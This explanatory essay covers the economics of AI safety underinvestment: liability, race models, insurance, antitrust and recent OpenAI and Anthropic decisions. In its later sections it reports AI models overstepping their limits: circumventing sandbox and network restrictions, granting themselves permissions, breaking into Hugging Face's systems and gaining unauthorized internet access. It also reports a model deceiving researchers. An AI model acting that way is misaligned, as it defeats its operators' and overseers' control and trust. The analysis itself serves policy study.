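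Investors who are willing to wait for profit may still refuse to fund safety research. Suppose a company can spend 100 on research that will prevent 300 of damage in ten years. If the company would otherwise have to pay for all the damage, a patient investor will approve the spending. If people outside the company would bear 270 of it, the research saves the company only 30, so it loses money even at a discount rate of zero.

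## Why even a patient company may spend too little on safety

Competition would remain a problem even if investors never discounted the future, and so would harm that companies don't pay for. Economists' models of both give a rough idea of how much a company would underspend on safety and which remedies could change its decision.

### The best safety budget, for the company and for everyone

Suppose a company is deciding how much to spend on preventing a disaster. If it cares only about money, it will choose the amount that minimises

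s + p(s) × L

Here s is safety spending, p(s) is the chance of a disaster at that level of spending, and L is the loss the company itself would bear.

The numbers that follow are invented. Assume that the chance of disaster is 2 per cent if the company spends nothing, and that each $1 billion it spends removes about 63 per cent of the remaining chance:

p(s) = 0.02 × e^(−s/k), with k = $1 billion

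The company should stop when another dollar of prevention would reduce its expected loss by only a dollar. That happens at

s = k × ln(0.02 × L / k)

A company cannot lose more than it is worth. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's value when it listed, the formula gives safety spending of about $3.4 billion. If the disaster would cost the world $100 trillion, roughly a year of global output, someone who counted everyone's losses would spend about $7.6 billion.

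The company's smaller budget leaves a 1 in 1,500 chance of disaster, compared with 1 in 100,000 under the larger one. Spending the extra $4.2 billion would cut the world's expected loss from about $67 billion to $1 billion. But it would cut the company's own expected loss by only slightly less than $1 billion, so a board that cared only about money would refuse. The calculation doesn't use a discount rate, so a more patient company would reach the same answer.

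The gap depends heavily on how expensive safety is. If each step of risk reduction cost ten times as much (k = $10 billion), the company would spend about $11 billion and the right amount would be $53 billion. Growth helps little, since doubling the company's value adds only about $0.7 billion to its safety budget in the original example.

The formula leaves out conscience. Anthropic's directors may legally spend the extra $4.2 billion, but only their convictions would lead them to do it.

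### Damages that nobody can collect

Courts are supposed to close this gap by making companies pay for the harm they cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains why courts often can't. People are "judgment proof" when they cannot pay in full what a court orders. Someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because they would lose everything either way.

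Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the company can lose only its $100 million. It may therefore spend too little on safety, and it may build a plant that it would not have built if it had to pay for the full loss.

Small companies have the weakest incentive to spend on safety. In the invented example, a start-up worth $50 billion or less would spend nothing on preventing the disaster, because even the first dollar of prevention would save it less than a dollar. Shavell proved more generally that when companies must pay for every accident they cause, those with few enough assets take no care.

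A negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it was careless, can work better because proper care frees the company from liability instead of only making an accident less likely. But the company in the example would still prefer to be careless, since proper care costs $7.6 billion, whereas spending $3.4 billion and accepting an expected loss of $1 billion costs $4.4 billion. Proper care would be cheaper only for a company worth more than about $37 trillion. A court would also need to know what proper care was, which is hard when the technology is new and developers disagree.

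### Why both companies go fast

Rivalry can lower safety spending even when a company would pay for all the harm it caused. For example, two AI companies might each have to choose between testing a new model carefully and rushing it out. The figures are invented and represent profit.

| | Company B is careful | Company B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A is careful** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
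| **Company A goes fast** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B is careful, A earns 8 by going fast and 4 by being careful. If B goes fast, A earns 2 by going fast and 1 by being careful. A does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both go fast and earn 2, although each would have earned 4 if both had been careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, as in Stein's account of managers who inflate their earnings.

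A charge of 5 on going fast reverses the result. A company that rushes against a careful rival now gets 3 instead of 8, which is less than the 4 it would earn by testing carefully. If its rival also rushes, it loses 3, which is again worse than testing carefully.

The charge has to be large enough and apply to both companies. With a charge of 3, going fast against a careful rival would still earn 5, so one company would rush while the other was careful. If only A faced the charge, A would be careful while B went fast and earned 8.

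This result depends on the assumption that being first is worth 8. If it were worth less than 4, because customers could easily switch to a better model a few months later, careful companies would have no reason to fear coming second. Whether being first in AI is worth that little is disputed, and the answer may differ between selling chatbots and building a system that speeds up its developer's own research.

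### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

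The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and if e is 1, it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds risk in the 1 in n cases (n being the number of teams) in which the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when gain and cost are equal:

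s = μ / (e × n)

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race in which teams can gain speed by skimping on safety. When no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, each chooses a safety level of μ/(ne), where μ is the importance of capability relative to safety, n is the number of teams, and e is their enmity, meaning how much each minds a rival winning. If the result is 1 or more, there is no risk of disaster. With μ and e both at 1, the risk is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60 per cent for five.

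Armstrong and his co-authors found, surprisingly, that the risk was always lowest when teams knew nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If every team knows its own capability, or everyone's, the risk with μ and e at 1 rises to 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners, while a team that knows nothing has to weigh its average chances.

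In the model, adding teams usually increases the danger, but it can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks with safety, and if capability matters much more than recklessness, adding teams makes it less likely that a weak one wins. With enmity at 0.5 and μ, the importance of capability relative to recklessness, at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

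The finding about information is in tension with most proposals for slowing AI down, which rely on companies or governments inspecting one another. The 2013 model allows no agreements. Its teams choose once and can't hold back on condition that the others do, so knowing more about rivals can only intensify the race. In a 2026 model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, two companies can adjust their pace as they go, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. If agreements are possible, companies need to see whether rivals are keeping them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes another obstacle of this kind, a delay before outsiders can see companies' internal models.

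Some experimental evidence is consistent with the race models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players chose less safe options when their opponent did and when they were behind. The researchers found these patterns in exploratory analysis and had not predicted them. Players risked only their own payoffs, so the experiment is evidence about rivalry but not about harm to others.

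### Separating rivalry from unpaid harm

The AI industry has both problems at once, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributes. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, put them in one model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) so that he could remove them one at a time.

In Gan's model, three companies are moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each decides how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research before each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three. A company that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

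Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce the accumulated hazard before a company will accept it. Companies bound by a common rule would accept a delay that cut the hazard by 0.25 percentage points. Without such a rule, each company counts only its own third of the hazard it creates but gets the full benefit of arriving early, so the threshold rises to 0.75 points. Competition for the prize raises it further, to about 8.3 points.

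| Arrangement | Share of compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
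| Four companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats them as illustrations. He also set the strength of the contest so that the companies would race at 50 per cent, so the model cannot show that the real contest is this strong. It does show that if companies would race that hard, impatience and harm they don't pay for are not enough to explain it.

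The share of the extra risk that comes from the contest between companies depends on which cause is removed first. Ending the contest first closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the companies first have to count all the hazard their own research adds, ending the contest afterwards closes only 39 per cent. The two causes multiply each other, because a company that counts a third of the harm needs only a third of the gain to justify going faster. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains about 65 per cent of the gap, or 44 per cent if the scenario starts from a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe.

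Gan's calculations also bear on antitrust policy. Moving from three companies to two lowers the risk from 75 to 53 per cent, which conflicts with Schneier's wish for stronger competition in AI. Gan assumes that adding a company does not by itself add danger. If each company does add a fixed amount of danger, the overall risk in Gan's examples still rises with the number of companies, but individual companies may slow down as more join.

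Requiring more safety work helps less than one might expect. When Gan raised every company's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of compute, they moved the rest of their compute into capability research. The chance of catastrophe fell only to about 54 per cent, compared with 6 per cent under a rule on speed.

Gan applied this argument to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. By his reasoning, audits might make each model safer, but every company would still gain just as much from being first.

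### Liability and insurance

If a company's assets are too small to cover the harm it might do, a government can make it buy insurance. In the invented example, a fair premium for covering the whole $100 trillion would be about $67 billion if the company spent $3.4 billion on safety, but only $1 billion if it spent $7.6 billion. The company would immediately spend the extra $4.2 billion to get the lower premium.

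Compulsory insurance works only if the insurer can see how careful the company is. Shavell showed that if the insurer cannot, requiring insurance makes things worse. A fully insured company then pays the same premium however it behaves, so it has no reason to take care, whereas an uninsured one risks its own assets. In his example, an electricity company might buy safety equipment that an insurer could check but skimp on training its operators. Shavell later added, in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (2004), that such rules can shut out companies with few assets that ought to be allowed to operate.

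Some insurers can partly observe how much care goes into an AI system. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, they often price AI policies by running simulated tests of how frequently a system makes mistakes, which amounts to an audit. But testing for ordinary errors is different from testing for a disaster that has never happened.

The more serious obstacle is that the available cover is too small. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for model errors, one thirty-thousandth of Anthropic's value at its listing. Insurers who specialise in AI estimate that the big companies could face liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest companies would gladly buy billions in cover, but that it doesn't exist.

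In its registration statement, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic likewise told investors that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Sellers (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company's insurance did not fully cover even an ordinary claim, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Many insurers are withdrawing from the market. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 American states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

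Some people in the industry have asked the US government to cover losses that insurers won't. This would lower L in the formula and reduce the company's reason to spend on safety, unless the government charged each company a price based on how careful it was. In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argues for a healthy insurance market because it would speed up the use of AI. Insurance that helps more businesses adopt a product is useful, but it doesn't necessarily make the product's developer cautious.

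Shavell listed other ways to deter a company that cannot pay for the harm it causes. Courts can extend liability to a richer party that controls the company, such as a parent corporation. For AI, that might eventually mean large investors or cloud suppliers, though they would need enough influence to improve safety. The state can also threaten managers with prison or regulate safety directly. Regulation doesn't depend on anyone's assets, but officials must know what to require. Shavell thought a combination would probably work best, since each approach has a flaw.

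Liability still encourages companies to prevent harms they could afford to pay for, and most harms are small enough for that. Section 230, a 1996 US law, has largely shielded web companies from lawsuits over what their users post. It may protect AI companies less, because their systems help to write the content. A company that expects to pay for a chatbot's bad medical advice has a reason to improve the chatbot, and the same improvement may prevent more serious harms.

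### Customers who pay for reliability

Buyers could reward care without a court's involvement. Suppose customers in the race table paid an extra 5 for a carefully tested model. A careful company would then earn 9 against a careful rival and 6 against a fast one, compared with 8 and 2 if it rushed. Like the charge of 5, the premium would make care the more profitable choice whatever the rival did.

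As with cybersecurity, customers will pay only for their own protection, and only if they can tell a careful company from a fast one. Even so, customer demand can support more safety work than these limits suggest. Bloomberg Law reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had been observed "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions" and granting themselves permissions they had not been given. A business that gives an AI agent access to its accounts has an interest in preventing this, and the work that protects the business would also protect strangers if an agent escaped its controls.

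Safety and usefulness no longer overlap when the customer intends harm. Someone planning a cyberattack wants a model that follows instructions reliably and never refuses. Honest customers may also resent refusals, since a model that declines suspicious requests will sometimes decline theirs. Where safety and usefulness conflict in this way, customers pay for the less safe product.

Contracts can shift some of the loss back to the company. Sellers reported that Anthropic's filing discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without an upper limit. Such a promise gives the company a direct interest in preventing those losses, but, like a court judgment, it is worth no more than the company can pay.

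### Agreements between companies

The companies in the race table would both be better off if they agreed to be careful. Such an agreement is hard to keep, because each could earn 8 by breaking it. It is also legally risky, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition, but they usually condemn price-fixing and deals to restrict output without considering any justification.

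Nicholas Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worked out where a pause would fall. He took four versions from a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, under which companies stop developing a model that fails tests for dangerous capabilities:

- A company that pauses on its own breaks no antitrust law, because it has agreed nothing with anyone.
- Companies that sign a contract to pause together run a considerable risk, because a court may see a plain restriction of output.
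- Companies could each sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would tell all of them to stop when one company's model failed. A court might still treat this as a joint restriction, but an independent auditor and objective tests would give the companies a better argument.
- Companies that pause because the law requires it are safe from antitrust claims.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for the industry to slow capability development until safety research caught up. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him the same day. Amodei wrote that coordinating the pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Within about a week, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI, and the complaint included both remarks (Stan 2026, *The AI slowdown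 pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs argue that paying subscribers are getting a worse product than competition would have given them.

AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, used the term "moat-digging" and suspects the largest companies of wanting rules that keep competitors out. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse, and *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* (PYMNTS) reported similar doubts among smaller technology companies.

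It is reasonable to be suspicious when companies agree to slow down. They also save money by doing so, and an outsider may be unable to tell whether they paused for safety or to protect profits. An agreement among today's leaders could also preserve their lead.

Other officials think the companies already have the freedom they need. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, the Justice Department's former antitrust chief, as saying companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". Stanley Woodward, who now runs the department's antitrust division, offered to meet any company with a specific concern and pointed to a 2014 policy statement that reassured businesses about sharing technical information on cyberattacks.

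That statement is a good precedent for swapping test results or warning a rival about a flaw, but it does not cover agreements about when to release a model or how capable to make it, which are the ones that would change the race. Kanter's remark is true of a company whose customers reward safety, but it does not help one that would earn 1 by being careful while its rival earned 8. Legal protection for joint research is also only partial, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, which the law firm Holland & Knight wrote for companies considering a deal. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a joint slowdown needed special protection.

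A law that required every company to pause in defined circumstances would avoid most of these problems. It would raise no antitrust problem, place the same burden on every company, and not rely on companies to police one another. Anthropic asked for mandatory checks on AI in November 2026, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* The obstacles are political, and an American law would not bind a Chinese company.

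In Gan's model, companies could also end the race by publishing all their discoveries immediately. No company could then get ahead, and each one's research would raise the danger for all of them, including itself, so they would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. Gan notes that in practice companies publish late, keep some work private, and cannot stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish. Immediate publication would also give dangerous methods to anyone who wanted them.

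### Is capitalism the cause?

In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams cut safety because they dislike losing. The model has no investors, customers or profits, so the teams could be companies, universities or armies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials in a race between the United States and China might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind. Such a race would also encourage secrecy, which would make public debate about the dangers harder.

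History gives little reason to expect governments to be more open than companies. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at the Soviet plutonium plant at Mayak, and the authorities did not acknowledge it until 1989. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Democracies have done similar things under military pressure. In 1949 the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, deliberately released radioactive iodine over the surrounding area, and local people learned of it only in the 1980s.

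These programmes had rivals but no shareholders, and secrecy protected the officials in charge from the people they harmed. The Soviet anthrax programme was especially reckless because the country continued it in secret after signing the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. Promises to hold back are as hard to enforce between governments as between companies.

A government has one advantage over a company in that it is accountable for more of the damage. If the American government counted a quarter of the $100 trillion loss as its own, the formula would give a safety budget of about $6.2 billion, much closer to the right figure than the company's $3.4 billion. Real officials might not make that calculation, because they do not bear the country's losses in the way that shareholders bear a company's, and a disaster may happen long after they have left office.

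O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) blame the economic system more directly. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, they argue that an economy devoted to endless growth will train AI to pursue growth too, at people's expense. They would limit the resources the industry can use, treat AI as a commons and favor tools under human control over autonomous systems.

Their argument is strongest on who gains from AI and how AI affects the environment. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who expects rich people to use AI to replace workers and blames capitalism for it. A monopoly could also do this without any race. The argument is weaker on disasters, because two countries that had given up economic growth could still each fear that the other would build a superhuman weapon first.

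Capitalism makes a race more dangerous by attracting more competitors and making the prize enormous. In Gan's model, halving the advantage of arriving first lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent. A tax on very large AI profits, or rules that made it easier for customers to switch providers, might therefore reduce the pressure to race without abolishing private companies, though neither would do anything about a military race.

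### Public, allied and nonprofit development

If the problem is too many developers, one solution is to have a single developer. Under Gan's formula, a lone company would choose the same slow pace as several companies bound by a common rule, because it would have no rivals to overtake and would bear all the hazard itself.

Haydn Belfield (2024) proposed something close to this in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The United States and its allies would train the most advanced models in a joint project with private companies, at highly secure facilities, and the remaining projects would gradually join it. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check safety standards, and only countries that met them could import the best AI chips. Belfield argues that the project would be safer, more legitimate and harder to misuse than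 one run by a large technology company or a single country.

Belfield's plan relies on chips being a bottleneck, and the evidence supports him on this. One to three companies control many of the steps in making advanced chips, whereas each of the sensitive nuclear goods that governments monitor has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But the plan also assumes that progress will continue to depend on huge amounts of compute, and Belfield concedes that it would be much less convincing if better methods made small training runs powerful enough. He also expects the institutions to take years or decades to build.

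Combining the developers would also concentrate their power. The governments in charge could use the world's most capable AI against their opponents or their own citizens, and no competitor could offer an alternative. A government that builds AI may also be a poor judge of its safety. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress broke it up in 1974, partly because critics thought it put promotion ahead of regulation.

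A nonprofit developer would still face the incentives in the race table, and it would have to raise the money that OpenAI's donors did not provide. In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. Keeping that promise would reduce the number of competitors, but Felstead points out that the charter doesn't specify which projects would qualify or how close they would have to be. He adds that once OpenAI and the other company agreed on terms, antitrust law might treat the arrangement as an illegal restriction of output.

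An allied project could end the race among American companies without ending the race with China. Belfield puts agreements with adversaries last in his sequence, after the allies have brought the remaining projects together. By then, the excluded governments would have watched their rivals pool chips, money and their best researchers for years, and might have concluded that they had to speed up their own work.

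## What AI companies did when safety cost them money

The race models predict that a company will cut corners on safety when being careful would lose it customers, but the companies in these models are hypothetical. Since 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic have several times had to choose between a safety measure and money. Caution that costs nothing is weak evidence of a company's priorities, so the useful cases are those in which the careful choice was expensive and outsiders can find out what the company did.

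### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to study alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The team was to focus on future systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the compute the company had secured by then, spread over four years.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years. The promise was expensive because the same chips could have trained new models or served ChatGPT's customers. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Days later Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received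 anything near 20 per cent and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

OpenAI set no yearly schedule, and the four years run until July 2027, so the company could argue that it still has time. But the team that was supposed to use the compute no longer exists, and OpenAI does not publish how it divides its chips between research and products. Outsiders know about the shortfall only from people who worked there.

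*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models for dangerous behaviour adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running them. This spending is for guarding existing models, whereas the 20 per cent OpenAI promised in 2023 was for research into controlling later ones.

### Quicker tests and a missing report

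OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers sometimes had only days to examine newer models. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some of the model's dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Both claims could be true, because automation speeds up routine tests but doesn't help much in finding dangers nobody thought to test for.

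The same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without the safety report, or system card, that usually accompanies its models. A spokesperson explained that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" (TechCrunch, *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). It is reasonable to do less for a weaker model if it adds no new danger. However, GPT-4.1 beat some of OpenAI's existing models on programming tests, and OpenAI alone decided which models counted as frontier.

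Neither case involved a large known sum. Shortened tests are nevertheless the kind of saving that Stein's model of short-sighted managers would predict.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made a more demanding promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, which set out rules for managing catastrophic risks. A clause quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* said the rules would require Anthropic "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its AI development outpaced its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened by describing a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

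A new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic said that the old approach faced a collective action problem. If one developer stopped while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

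Anthropic now promises to hold back in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

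The most likely situation is between the two, with several companies close together and at least one of them careless. In that case, Anthropic promises to publish reports on its risks and its goals for reducing them, but does not promise to delay.

A company that promises to be careful only as long as its rivals are can give them a reason to be careful too. In the race table, a company that went fast against a careful rival earned 8. If the rival will be careful only as long as everyone else is, going fast earns 2 and being careful earns 4. This works only if each company can see what the other is doing, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

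People close to Anthropic disagreed with many outsiders about whether it had broken its word. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay defending the change, pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter replied that if the promise had always depended on rivals, Anthropic could have said so directly in the policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some no longer put any value on such promises from AI companies.

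The critics are more persuasive about how readers understood the promise. A promise to pause matters most when rivals are not pausing, which is when Anthropic reserved the right to withdraw it. But Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, thought it better for a company to be honest about what it will do than to keep a written commitment it would not honour. Dropping the promise also saved Anthropic nothing at the time, since by its own account the situation the promise covered had not arisen, but it avoided a cost Anthropic expected to face later.

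Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the decision. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot judge the report. Staff see the unredacted reports, which makes a misleading one harder to hide.

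The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) kept the appendix on competitors. In October, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that the company was preparing a policy on how fast research itself should proceed, which partly returned to the scaling policy's original subject.

### Refusing the Pentagon

The same week it dropped the pause, Anthropic kept a different promise at some expense. It had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense, which wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not agree to its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

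At the end of February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that threatened its sales to military contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. When Anthropic listed its shares in November, the reporter Andrew Moran still counted the clash among the company's controversies.

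The contract was worth at most 0.6 per cent of the $33.2 billion that Anthropic took in during the first nine months of 2026. The label was the larger threat, because it could have driven away customers who had no interest in the dispute. Publicity made up for part of the loss, and Claude's app rose to the top of Apple's American download chart that weekend.

Outsiders can check this case better than most because both sides argued it in public and in court. It shows that Anthropic will lose a powerful customer over a principle, even when a rival is ready to take the business. It is weaker evidence about whether the company would slow its research, because refusing a customer does not make its models fall behind its competitors'.

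### OpenAI stops training

In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research where they could execute code or reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume.

Early in August, OpenAI found signs that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety rules. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to sell. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold, although smaller-scale training and evaluations continued.

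OpenAI said the stronger security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Work on customer products continued, and GPT-6 Astra was on sale by early September. The pause therefore delayed models that would earn money later and had little effect on current income.

Anthropic took the opposite position that month, saying it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported this and noted that the two companies seemed to have swapped roles. The evidence did not obviously favour Anthropic. Britain's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models during cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). At the end of August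 Anthropic said it had halted cyber evaluations run by outsiders and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI, it had stopped the work most likely to cause another accident and continued the rest.

OpenAI paused again in September, after one of its research models gained unauthorized internet access. This time it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and disconnected the training systems from the internet.

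METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI for safety, reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The public has only OpenAI's word that the September pause lasted until the danger was under control.

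### The release OpenAI cancelled

GPT-6.1 Astra was a more direct test, because OpenAI had a finished product to sell. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the company had planned to release the model in October and expected a major improvement, especially on long tasks without human help. In internal tests, the model went beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers. OpenAI held it back in late September, saying it fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on telling users what it had done.

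On 17 November, days before Anthropic's shares began trading, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an improved Astra, depending on when in October OpenAI would have released the first one. OpenAI was still selling GPT-6 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna, so it kept its existing sales but missed some additional ones.

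The replacement was no weaker. OpenAI rated it Critical for cyberattacks and High for biology and chemistry. It was also the company's first public model rated High for speeding up AI research, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). OpenAI said it had extended its monitoring and tightened its filters. The episode shows that OpenAI will delay a model that disobeys instructions, a fault that paying customers would also notice. No case has yet tested whether it would hold back an obedient model because of its capabilities.

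### Calls for everyone to slow down

Employees signed a letter about the pace of AI in July 2026, before any chief executive took up the subject. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies give evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of development, and that the United States seek cooperation with China on safety. He thought slowing down by "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic unilaterally committed only to the evaluator access. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

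Zuckerberg's example does not settle the disagreement. A company may delay one faulty model without any agreement, but Amodei was concerned that all the models were improving faster than anyone's ability to control them. No company can fix that by repairing its own product while the others continue developing theirs.

On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to train and release its systems and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", Hindustan Times reported. Anthropic had made that promise conditional in February, but Amodei stated it without conditions. His public statement included no test of whether the company was keeping the promise, and nobody was appointed to enforce it.

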